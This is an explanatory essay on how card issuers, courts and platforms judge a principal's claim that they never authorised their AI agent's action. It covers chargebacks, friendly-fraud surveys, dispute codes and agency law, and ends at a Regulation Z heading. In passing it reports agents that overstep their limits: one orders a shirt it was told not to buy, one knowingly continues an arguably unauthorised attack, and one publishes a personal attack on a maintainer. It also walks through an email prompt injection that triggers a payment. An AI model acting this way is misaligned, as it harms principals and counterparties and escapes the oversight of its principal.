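# Attributing intent when principals deny authorising their AI agent's actions

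## The disputed action and the explanations that compete for it

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, its principal, by calling tools and services. It can search shops, send email, edit files and pay bills. Sometimes an agent acts in the principal's name and the principal then denies having authorised the action. This denial is called a repudiation, and whoever assesses it is the adjudicator. The adjudicator may be a card issuer, a court, a platform, or an investigator inside the company that deployed the agent. Assessing a repudiation is hard because it may be true or false, each for several different reasons, and the usual records look the same either way.

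Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives a small example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but tells it not to buy one. The agent picks out a shirt and orders it, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer can produce an order from the user's account, the company that runs the agent can produce the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can produce the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set. The records of a $40,000 transfer or a prescription refill could have the same gap.

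In this example, the user is the principal and the retailer is the counterparty, the party the agent dealt with. The provider is the company that runs the agent and usually keeps its logs. A payment service processes the charge, and the user normally complains to the bank that issued the card.

### From instruction to receipt

The provider's software combines the user's sentence with standing instructions from the provider and notes from earlier sessions, then adds the contents of each page the agent opens. The agent works from all of this text, which is called the context. The user will probably never see the parts they didn't write.

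The model produces reasoning text from the context, as a running draft of what it has found and what it might do next. It then produces a tool call, a structured request to do something outside the model, such as opening a page or placing an order. The provider's software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. The trace is the ordered record of inputs, reasoning text, calls and results, and usually only the provider has it.

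To place an order, the agent also needs a credential. Often this is an access token under OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one application act on an account at another company. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier, and it can stay valid whatever today's instruction is. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do. They point out that ordinary token permissions, such as "send email" or "read files", do not encode the task, the recipient or the chain of people and software behind the request. A token that permits checkout therefore still works when the agent has been instructed not to buy. The retailer receives a usable token but not the instruction, which stays inside the provider's system, so the order goes through and the user gets a receipt and a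 charge on their card.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. According to Surapani and colleagues, the service at the end of the chain often sees only who holds the credential. The retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order or for what task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, describes an issuing bank that can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The user knows what they typed, or thinks they do, and sees the receipt, but doesn't see what happened in between.

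In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test suite for fraud detection in agent payments, Srivastava and Paul (2026) divide the available evidence into five levels: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the settlement system, the counterparty and the principal. They note that no single party observes all five. Outsiders studying such cases have even less evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) criticise incident reporting for relying largely on public data, which leaves out the agent's reasoning text and browser history.

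### Seven explanations for one order

If the user tells the bank, "I never authorised that," at least seven explanations fit. They differ in what the principal authorised, what the agent's reasoning or internal state encoded about the principal's wishes, and what the principal believes when they complain. Regret, mistaken memory and false denial fit only if the example is changed so that the user did, at some point, tell the agent to go ahead and buy.

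| Explanation | What the principal authorised | What the agent represented | What the principal now believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A search only | That the instruction allowed the order | That they did not authorise it, correctly |
| Misalignment | A search only | That the order went against the user's wishes | That they did not authorise it, correctly |
| Manipulation | A search only | Often, that text planted by a third party was a request to follow | That they did not authorise it, correctly |
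| Use of the account by another person | Nothing; someone else asked for the shirt | That its user wanted the shirt | That they did not authorise it, correctly |
| Regret | The purchase | That the user wanted the shirt, correctly | That they authorised it and should not have |
| Mistaken memory | The purchase | That the user wanted the shirt, correctly | That they did not authorise it, wrongly |
| False denial | The purchase | That the user wanted the shirt, correctly | That they authorised it, whatever they tell the bank |

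Misreading and misalignment differ only in what the agent understood its principal to want. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate an AI system's bad actions, makes the same distinction, calling an action misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* recounts a case that fits the misalignment row, in which an agent noted in its reasoning that an attack on another company was arguably unauthorised and carried on.

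Manipulation differs from the other explanations in the list because it names a cause outside the agent, and it can overlap with them. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the payment. The first agent may well have represented the payment as something its user wanted, in which case it also misread its instructions. The case still counts as manipulation because the payment would not have happened without the planted text.

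A user who only regrets buying the shirt has not denied authorising it. If they then say they never authorised it, either they have come to believe this, or they know it is false, or they mean that they authorised a shirt but not that particular one. Larger tasks leave more room for disputes over such details. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was within the agent's authority to spend, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The agent may have misread the family's instructions, or the family may regret giving vague ones. The answer depends on exactly what they said about the weekend and the beach, and an honest family might not be sure.

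Some cases do not fit any row well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Misreading is the nearest fit, since the agent did not represent the deal as unwelcome, but the agent relied on an outdated limit rather than misunderstanding any words.

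The receipt records a shirt, the user's account, a card and a successful payment, as one would expect under every row of the table. More data of the same kind from the retailer or the bank would not help much, because the agent can present a genuine credential in all seven cases. The agent's conduct does not show which explanation is correct either. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the observation that a worrying action can have a cause as harmless as confusion, so behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment.

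The provider's copy of the instruction is better evidence. In the original example it contains the ban on buying, which counts heavily against regret, mistaken memory and false denial. But a later message, perhaps from another device or session, could have lifted the ban, so the adjudicator has to know that the record is complete. The adjudicator also cannot tell from the instruction whether the agent misread the ban, ignored it, or followed text written by a stranger.

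In 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent's account then published a long personal attack on him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was published. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand while posing as an agent. He had no logs of the agent's activity outside the code-hosting site GitHub, so he relied on indirect evidence, such as a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity and the different apostrophe styles in the operator's text and the agent's.

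Those odds are one injured party's judgement, though a careful one. By their own account, the operator had sent the agent messages such as "respond how you want". So even if they are telling the truth that they never ordered an attack, they may still have authorised whatever reply the agent came up with.

### Why false denials worry the payments industry

Agents are only now starting to spend money on ordinary payment networks. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported in June that Visa had embedded its network in ChatGPT, so that the chatbot can buy from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. OpenAI followed in November with ChatGPT Wallet, which still asks the user to approve every purchase. That approval gives an adjudicator evidence to examine. Wagman expects the approval step to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time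 only speeds up checkout. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, likewise expects the agent to offer to stop checking after a thousand approvals. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of global banks fears agentic shopping will outpace consumer protections.

Part of the worry is that a cardholder can dispute a card payment with the issuing bank, which may then reverse it (a chargeback). Merchants already deal with friendly fraud, where the cardholder disputes a purchase that they made or allowed. Srivastava and Paul predict that agents will make this a much bigger problem. They argue that the easiest attack on reversible payments is to claim that the agent acted without authorisation, and they expect that attack to dominate "wherever a chargeback exists". They call the claim unfalsifiable today,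 because nothing records what the principal delegated. Identity checks don't help, because they can establish only that the right party used the credential, which is true of an agent's purchase.

The reasoning is plausible, but the prediction rests on reasoning alone. Both authors work at Gordon AI, a payments company, and so have a commercial interest in how seriously people take this kind of fraud. Their data come from a system where payments are final, and they have no agent traffic from a reversible one. They do not estimate the size of the effect, and their benchmark does not test for a dishonest principal. "Unfalsifiable" is also too strong in general, because the provider in the shirt example did record the instruction, and the industry is beginning to adopt mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal allows. It does fit cases where a retailer or bank cannot obtain such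 records or has no reason to trust them.

### What happened, and who pays

Rules often determine who bears the $30 loss without settling whether the user authorised the shirt. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, explains that US law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presumes a transfer was authorised if the consumer supplied credentials for an agent to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Under that presumption, the bank refuses a refund both to a user whose agent misread the request and to a user who is lying about it. Card network rules are more favourable to the cardholder. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer generally refunds the cardholder for an unauthorised transaction and may then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can produce sufficient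 evidence of authorisation. If the merchant has none, both users get the refund.

Visa plans to keep asking whether the consumer really intended a disputed purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell admitted to Ortutay and Sweet that the answer to both might be yes and yet "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Misreading, misalignment and manipulation all happen between the consumer's decision and the merchant's processing. Wagman lists five parties who might pay for the resulting losses: a user whose instruction was ambiguous, the provider of a model that misunderstood it, a merchant whose own agent negotiated harder, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. No rule currently determines which of them pays. Wagman would set one in advance, for example based on which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. An adjudicator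 could apply such a rule without finding out what happened inside the agent.

It still matters which explanation is true, because refunding every user who denies authorising an action would also pay those who are lying, while refunding none would leave users to pay for the provider's errors. The right fix also depends on the explanation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, if a model deleted something out of confusion, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until the user approves them should be enough, but a model that did it as intentional subversion would get round the filter.

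People disagree about how much of the factual question anyone can answer. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that nobody can verify an intention against a later outcome, because intent "has no such after". The feedback users give after the agent has acted is noisy and depends heavily on how things turned out. For example, a user who likes a shirt the agent bought may never mention that they had told it not to buy it. If that is right, an adjudicator should give more weight to what the principal said before the order than to anything they say after the charge arrives.

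## What chargeback research shows about denied purchases

Many of the disputes that card issuers handle come from people who say they never authorised a charge. Visa alone processed about 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4*, a guide from the payment processor RapidCents. Most of what banks and merchants know about denied purchases comes from ordinary shopping with no AI agent involved, but it is still the closest thing to a track record for judging principals' denials.

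### How a chargeback proceeds

Suppose a cardholder finds a $30 charge for a shirt and tells the issuing bank that they didn't buy it. They usually have 120 days to do this, according to *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* by Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants. The bank files the claim under a reason code, which determines what evidence can answer it. Visa uses code 10.4 when a cardholder denies taking part in an online, phone or mail-order purchase, 13.1 when they say the shirt never arrived, and 13.3 when they say it isn't what the shop described. Under the last two codes, nobody needs to ask whether the cardholder authorised the purchase.

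The cardholder's bank often gives the cardholder a provisional credit for the $30, which it can take back if the merchant wins. The claim goes through the card network to the merchant's bank, the acquirer. In fraud cases, Visa assigns liability automatically as soon as the cardholder's bank files, according to the payments company SeamlessChex, but in disputes about the goods it leaves liability open at first. For online purchases, the networks put fraud losses on the merchant, so the merchant has to win the money back.

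To contest a chargeback, the shop sends evidence through its acquirer, such as login records, a receipt or proof of delivery. Visa allows 30 days for each response, though the shop's payment processor may set a shorter deadline. The issuer then accepts or rejects the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, either can take the case to Visa for binding arbitration.

The procedure can end without anyone finding out who bought the shirt. A shop loses if it misses the deadline or decides that $30 isn't worth the paperwork, and either way the bank records a successful fraud claim. The outcome of a dispute is therefore poor evidence of whether the cardholder was telling the truth, which is a serious problem for research on friendly fraud.

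### Four causes under one name

Friendly fraud, or first-party misuse, covers at least four situations. In the most innocent, the cardholder bought something, forgot about it, and then didn't recognise the company name on their statement. This is the mistaken memory case from the shirt example.

Purchases by family members are harder to classify. Visa's *What every merchant needs to know about friendly fraud* (2022) gives the example of children who use a parent's card with the parent's approval. A more recent Visa page about chargebacks includes relatives who use a saved card "without the cardholder's full awareness". The industry can count both cases as friendly fraud, even though a parent who approved the purchase is wrong to dispute it, while one who knew nothing about it may be telling the truth when they say they didn't authorise it.

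Regret can also lead customers to dispute a purchase with a false denial. In *What is friendly fraud?*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com, Oozeerally (2025) describes a customer who regrets a purchase, misses the return window and then tells the bank that they were a victim of fraud.

Finally, some people dispute purchases to keep the goods without paying. Oozeerally reports that organised groups sell this as a service, making refund claims on a customer's behalf.

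Merchants understandably group all four situations together, since they lose the same $30 in each. But an adjudicator can learn very little about whether a particular cardholder is lying from a rate of "friendly fraud" that includes forgetful people and unsuspecting parents.

### What the surveys measured

The most detailed survey is in *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (Mattei and van Wezel, 2025), a report by Datos Insights, an advisory firm whose clients include banks and payment companies. Visa distributes the report. In spring 2024, the firm asked bank account holders in three countries whether they had ever disputed a transaction "knowing that you or someone in your family made it". The report gives the total sample as 2,276, but the country samples add up to 2,476.

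| Answer | United States (1,026 people) | United Kingdom (1,022) | Singapore (428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, I was mistaken | 12% | 8% | 15% |
| Yes, I couldn't pay for it | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Yes, I didn't want to pay for it | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| No | 78% | 83% | 69% |

In the report's headline figures, about 10% of people in the US and UK, and 16% in Singapore, admit to disputing a purchase they made. These figures exclude people who answered "I was mistaken", which was the most common "yes" answer in all three countries and accounts for about half of all "yes" answers.

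The question is confusing. Someone who knew they had made a purchase could hardly have disputed it by mistake, so many respondents were probably thinking of charges they recognised only later. The question also includes purchases by relatives, so even the people who "didn't want to pay" may not have bought the item themselves. However, Mattei and van Wezel point out that some people won't admit to this behaviour, so the true rate is likely higher.

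Other surveys give very different results. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024, updated June 2026) reports that 48% of consumers have disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate. That figure also comes from research with Datos Insights, but it is three to six times the share who answered "I was mistaken" in the firm's 2024 survey. Mastercard's article doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the question. According to RapidCents, Visa found that 35% of cardholders had at some point mistaken a legitimate transaction for fraud. Presumably not everyone who makes that mistake disputes the charge, so Mastercard's figure should be the lower of the two. Since it is higher, the two surveys must have asked different questions or different kinds of people.

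Checkout.com's 2025 survey of online shoppers in the UK and US seems to show much more dishonesty, but it was about seeking refunds, which customers can do dishonestly without denying that they authorised the purchase. For example, they might tell the shop that the parcel arrived empty. Oozeerally reports that 25% had deliberately sought a refund at least twice after receiving the item they wanted, and 63% had never done so.

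Sift, which sells fraud-detection software, surveyed a narrower group, consumers who had filed a dispute. Visa reported in 2022 that nearly one in five of them had made a false claim to get their money back on a legitimate purchase. That figure doesn't show what share of disputes were false, because someone who filed nine honest disputes and one false one counts the same as someone who filed only false ones.

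Banks and merchants have also estimated first-party fraud as a share of disputes, which is closer to what an adjudicator needs. In Mattei and van Wezel's surveys, 18 financial institutions put it at 14% of their chargebacks, while merchants put it at 21% of theirs. Mastercard and the research firm Javelin reported around 20% of disputes in 2025, again from merchants and issuers. Visa's figure is also around 20%, but as a share of fraudulent disputes only. That fits the banks' 14%, because they attributed another 57% of chargebacks to third-party fraud, so first-party fraud made up about a fifth of their fraud cases.

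Mattei and van Wezel think the merchants' estimate is closer to the truth, because merchants can see the device, email address and delivery address behind an order. That is a fair point, but a merchant that has lost both the goods and the payment has a reason to suspect its customer, and a bank has a reason to believe a customer it wants to keep. None of these surveys checked respondents' classifications against cases with a known answer.

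Estimates of the money lost vary even more. Visa's 2022 article cites the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, for losses of more than $25 billion a year. Mattei and van Wezel put first-party card fraud at about $3 billion worldwide in 2022. The two figures almost certainly measure different things.

Nearly all of these organisations sell or help to promote products that prevent fraud or chargebacks. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, but it probably affects which ones they emphasise. Mattei and van Wezel's executive summary, for instance, omits the "I was mistaken" answers.

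The best-supported finding is that banks and merchants suspect the cardholder in roughly 14% to 21% of disputes. This range measures suspicion and covers all causes of friendly fraud. The consumer survey also gives good reason to think that honest mistakes are a large part of the problem, perhaps as large as deliberate abuse. These findings can't be combined to estimate the share of disputes that are lies, because the survey counted people who had ever made a dispute rather than the disputes themselves. None of the surveys measured how often "I never authorised that" is a lie, which limits their use as a starting probability in any single case.

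### Inferring authorisation from earlier purchases

A shop can rarely show who was holding the phone when an order came in. Instead, the card networks let it argue from the cardholder's past behaviour. Visa's version, Compelling Evidence 3.0, took effect in April 2023 and applies only to code 10.4. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) sets out the original requirements:

- The merchant must find two earlier purchases on the same card, between 120 and 365 days before the date on which the dispute is processed, with no fraud report against either.
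- At least two of four data elements must match between those purchases and the disputed one: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device identifier (or "fingerprint") and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection.
- One of the matching elements must be the device or the IP address.
- The merchant must also supply a description of the item.

If the evidence qualifies, the dispute is invalid and liability moves from the merchant to the issuer.

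For example, a customer buys boots from a shop in February and a bag in June. In December they deny buying a coat. All three orders came from the same login and IP address, and the customer never reported the boots or the bag as fraud. Visa's rule then treats the customer as having taken part in buying the coat. According to Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2022), the earlier purchases must be old enough that the issuer's window for disputing them has closed, so a scarf bought in October would not help the shop.

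The rule is a clever way around the lack of direct evidence. The customer had months to object to the boots and the bag and didn't, which suggests that the login and internet connection are theirs. Requiring a device or IP address presumably makes the rule harder to satisfy for a thief who has stolen only a password.

But the rule can't distinguish between people who share a home. If a teenager orders the coat on the family tablet, the login, address, device and connection can all match, even if the parent truthfully denies buying it. The rule also doesn't help a merchant with a new customer, because a first-time buyer has no history to compare, as Visa acknowledged in 2022. And a matching record doesn't show why the customer denied the purchase, so someone who forgot buying the coat looks the same as someone who is lying.

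Visa has since extended the system. Since October 2025, it has automatically qualified US transactions made through Visa Secure, its system for authenticating online shoppers. Vendors citing Visa's April 2026 rulebook say broader changes took effect for disputes processed from 24 October 2026. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports, citing Visa's own summary of changes, that the earlier purchases may now come from more than one merchant. Citing other published summaries, it adds that a linked credential such as a payment token can count as the same card, and that a login with an agent's payment provider can count as a customer login. It advises merchants to confirm these last two changes with their acquirer.

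RapidCents adds two restrictions. An acquirer can submit only data from transactions it processed itself, so a merchant can't search the customer's entire purchase history. A device identifier and a device fingerprint also now count as one element, so the merchant needs a different element to complete the pair.

Mastercard launched its equivalent, First-Party Trust, in the US in October 2024. It lets a merchant send the issuer data that connects the disputed purchase to the customer's history, and moves liability to the issuer if the merchant meets the criteria.

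The issuer must then decide whether to hold its customer liable. Mattei and van Wezel asked 11 institutions what they did when merchants invoked Visa's rule. On average, the institutions held the cardholder liable in 64% of cases and absorbed the loss in the other 36%. Banks sometimes write off a loss to keep a customer happy, so a cardholder can get a refund even when the evidence suggests they made the purchase.

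Of 165 merchants that used the system, 93% called it effective or very effective at avoiding liability. That shows that merchants win disputes with it, but not that it identifies the right customers. About half of the 23 banks surveyed had no opinion on whether it worked against first-party fraud, and some worried that nobody checks the quality of the merchants' data. Mattei and van Wezel suggest that banks compare this data with the device and IP address from the customer's own mobile banking sessions. This would be a useful independent check, at least for purchases that people make themselves.

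### Dispute rules for purchases by agents

As of October 2026, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's published list of reason codes included one for purchases by agents. The bank instead uses whichever existing code fits the cardholder's complaint. Chargeflow works through the likely codes:

| What happened | Visa code | Mastercard code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its limits, but the cardholder doesn't recognise the order | 10.4 | 4837 or 4863 |
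| The agent exceeded its price cap or bought the wrong category or quantity | 10.4 | 4837 |
| The agent stayed within its limits but picked the wrong variant | 13.3 | 4853 |
| The cardholder gave a vague instruction and the agent interpreted it | 10.4 or 13.3 | 4837 or 4853 |
| The cardholder withdrew permission, but standing orders continued | 13.2 | 4841 |
| Someone hijacked or impersonated the agent, or stole the credentials | 10.4 | 4837 |

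Code 10.4 therefore covers forgotten orders, agents that broke their limits and theft. Disputes from cardholders who lie about an agent's purchase would presumably get this code too. Vague instructions are especially hard to classify, because the code depends on whether the cardholder says "I didn't authorise this" or "this isn't what I wanted", and both may reasonably describe the same order. Counting agent disputes by reason code would show researchers what cardholders complained about, but not what the agents did.

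Visa has published rules for agents, which Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the rules define agentic transactions and set requirements for the companies that provide them. But no network rule assigns the cost of an agent's error to the company that runs the agent, and the merchant still has to answer the dispute. When the networks monitor merchants for excessive chargebacks, they count disputes about agents' orders towards the same limits as any others.

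American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible errors where an agent departs from what the cardholder wanted. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* quotes the company's management calling it an "industry-first commitment". According to Chargeflow, the cover applies to US credit cards if the agent is registered with American Express and the company has received the cardholder's authenticated purchase intent. The cardholder must also try to return the item first where possible.

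This promise is about who pays, but its conditions also produce evidence of what happened. American Express can compare the order with an intention it has on file, so it doesn't have to rely on what the cardholder remembers after the charge arrives. The cover would be much less useful for a purchase like the shirt if the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system.

PayPal takes almost the opposite approach. Its Seller Protection programme "does not assess AI intent or behavior". For people and agents alike, the company looks at whether someone authorised the payment, whether the item arrived and whether the seller answered in time. This makes sense for a parcel that never arrived, since the agent's reasoning is irrelevant. It works less well when the principal says an order went beyond their instructions, because PayPal still has to decide whether the payment was authorised,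 and the answer may depend on what they told the agent.

### What carries over to agents

Systems like Compelling Evidence 3.0 are good at connecting a purchase to the cardholder's usual account and devices, which is what the adjudicator needs to know if a stranger may have stolen the card. But that connection is rarely in doubt when an agent placed the order, and the adjudicator must instead decide whether the agent's access covered this order.

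Until October the rule was also hard to use for agents' orders because, as Chargeflow notes, they often carry the IP address or device of the agent's platform. Accepting a login with an agent's provider would make matching easier, but it could also make a poor inference look stronger. Suppose the user who said not to buy the shirt had let the same agent make two other purchases in the spring. The provider login would match, and the IP address may match too because all three orders came from the provider's servers, but that address might also match thousands of other customers. If the new rule works as the vendors describe, the shop might defeat the fraud claim even though the provider's log records the user's instruction not to buy.

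Proof of delivery has a similar weakness. Visa's *Dispute Resolution Rules Will Be Expanded for Compelling Evidence for Keyed Transactions* defines compelling evidence to include material meant to show that the cardholder received the goods or otherwise benefited. A thief would usually send a shirt somewhere else, so delivery to the cardholder's home is decent evidence against theft. But an agent will send even an unwanted shirt to the correct address. Keeping and wearing the shirt may affect whether the user deserves a refund, but it doesn't establish that they authorised the order.

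Purchase history could still be informative if adjudicators looked at what the agent bought. If a user has let an agent reorder the same coffee every month for a year, a complaint about the thirteenth bag is probably not about the agent's authority to buy coffee. But that history is little evidence of whether the user authorised a $900 espresso machine. Visa's rule requires the merchant to describe the item, but its matching criteria are accounts, addresses and devices, not what was bought.

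The finding about honest mistakes probably applies to agents' purchases too, and agents may make such mistakes more common. People forget purchases they made themselves, and an agent can buy something while its user is asleep. Chargeflow's fraud strategist, Ben Herut, has seen disputes where an agent reordered a product based on past behaviour and the customer never consciously approved the order. Chargeflow doesn't say how many. Some of these customers will have forgotten a standing instruction and others will never have given one, so an adjudicator shouldn't treat a sincere denial as false just because the agent had permission to shop.

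Adjudicators also have to consider that the person making the claim may have forged their evidence. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms, with one person in both groups. The interviewees described customers using AI to add mould to photos of durians and cracks to the edges of shoes. One merchant said that one manipulated photo had supported claims against four shops. Many of these claims were for refunds without a return, so nobody had to inspect the product.

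Merchants and platforms responded by examining image metadata, searching for earlier copies of a photo and asking for videos from several angles. Customers often refused to provide the videos. Merchants often gave in because proving the fraud would have cost more than the product. One platform worker said that claims for 20 yuan or less (about $3) were basically approved automatically.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how common these forgeries are, and most of their cases rest on the judgement of people whose job is to be suspicious of refund claims, so some supposed fakes may have been real photos of bad fruit. But one platform worker also described customers forging chat records to show that a merchant had agreed to a refund, and a principal could forge a chat with an agent in the same way. Faking a screenshot of a conversation that includes the words "don't buy anything" takes very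 little skill. An adjudicator should get the conversation from the provider, or from another record that the principal could not have edited after the charge appeared.

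## Authority in law: when a principal is bound by an agent's act

The user may still have to pay for the shirt even if the provider hands over the complete conversation and it includes the words "don't buy anything". A person can owe money for a purchase they never wanted if they gave someone else the authority to make it, or acted as though they had. Courts developed these rules for human delegates such as employees and brokers, and US card payment rules borrow from them.

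### How a delegate's act binds a principal

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides actual authority, which is authority the principal has given the delegate, into two kinds. Express authority comes from what the principal states, such as a user telling an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each. Implied authority comes from the circumstances, custom, or what the stated task reasonably requires. A user who asks an agent to place the regular grocery order every Sunday has presumably allowed it to replace a brand of milk that is out of stock.

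Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, comes from what the principal leads the counterparty to believe. Suppose a company tells a supplier that its procurement agent can spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 without telling the supplier. If the agent orders $15,000 of hardware, the company probably has to pay. The agent had no actual authority for that order, but the supplier reasonably relied on what the company had told it.

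A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If an agent books a hotel when the user only wanted a list of hotels, and the user reads the confirmation and decides to stay there, a court will generally treat the booking as if the user had authorised it from the start. The principal must know the important facts when they accept.

In the shirt example, the user expressly authorised the agent to search but told it not to buy, so it had no implied authority to buy. The shop could argue for apparent authority because the user let the agent use a logged-in account with a saved card. But if the order looked like any other online order, the shop may not have known that an agent was involved, and so may not have relied on the agent's authority. Ratification might be a better argument if the user wore the shirt for a month before complaining. A court could then find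 the user bound by the order while accepting that they had told the agent not to place it.

### What the analogy with human agents loses

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents under the common law, the body of law that courts build up through their decisions. It quotes the scholar Bellia, who wrote that giving bots actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". One reason is that the legal definition of agency requires both parties to agree, and software doesn't agree to anything. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency arises when one person agrees that another will act for them and under their control, and the other person agrees to do so.

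A human who agrees to act as an agent takes on duties. In most US states, an estate agent helping someone buy a home must tell the buyer if anyone else is paying them, and can't continue with divided loyalties unless the buyer consents. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, uses this example and leaves open whether the same rules apply to AI shopping agents. A human agent who exceeds their authority can also be sued. An AI agent has no money, so a principal who can't recover a loss from the provider must bear it.

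The analogy also loses a distinction between misreading and misalignment that matters for finding out what happened. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, that a delegate has actual authority for an act only if they reasonably believe the principal has consented to it. For humans, at least, this rule separates the two. An assistant told to "find me a shirt" had authority to buy one if they reasonably took the request as permission, but not if they knew the boss would object.

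To apply that rule to software, a court would have to decide whether a model can believe something and how to tell if it does. I doubt many judges would want to do this in a dispute over a $30 shirt.

 

A judge would more likely consider how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction. This test is workable, but its result is the same whether the agent misread the ban or knowingly ignored it.

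A court could avoid some of these problems by treating the provider as the legal agent, since a company can make agreements and pay damages. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an early step in this direction. A US court let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. The court had not decided whether the claims were true, and screening job applicants is very different from making a purchase for someone.

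### Debit cards and Regulation E

If the agent paid for the shirt with a US debit card, the dispute with the bank comes under Regulation E. The text is in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
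- The consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account) to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Under the official comments, the consumer is fully liable if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given.

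If this exclusion applies, the consumer loses the caps on liability for unauthorised transfers. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, those caps are $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and $500 if they miss that deadline but report it within 60 days.

The shirt user can argue that the agent had no actual authority to buy and that they got no benefit, especially if they returned the shirt unworn. They could also argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because software is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation. But that definition also counts against them, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the provider initiated it, the provider is an organisation and therefore a person,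 and a user who saved their card in its app has arguably given it the access device.

The user has a better argument if the agent used a card saved with the shop, because they may have given the provider only a shop login, not a card or bank login. The bank could reply that the shop login was a "means of access" to the account because the agent could use it to spend money from the account. The definition of "means of access" doesn't clearly settle this. The instruction not to buy doesn't help the user here, because they gave it to the agent and not to the bank.

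Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and banks largely settled, with users responsible for what follows when they hand credentials to a third party, "human or AI". But the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unresolved whether authorising an agent amounts to providing an access device. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to be right when the user gave the provider their card than when the agent used a card saved elsewhere.

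The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that Regulation E also treats an "incorrect" transfer as an error, and asks what happens if an agent uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The consumer could argue that the transfer was incorrect, but if the right amount went to the shop that sold the nuggets, it's hard to say what was incorrect about it.

It is harder to classify a transfer that an agent was manipulated into making. A transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud, and CFPB guidance also covers third parties who fraudulently gain access to an account, for example with stolen login details. But someone who plants text on a web page may get the agent to use the card or login without ever obtaining either. A court might see this as fraudulent access, but the wording was not designed for it.

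### Credit cards and Regulation Z

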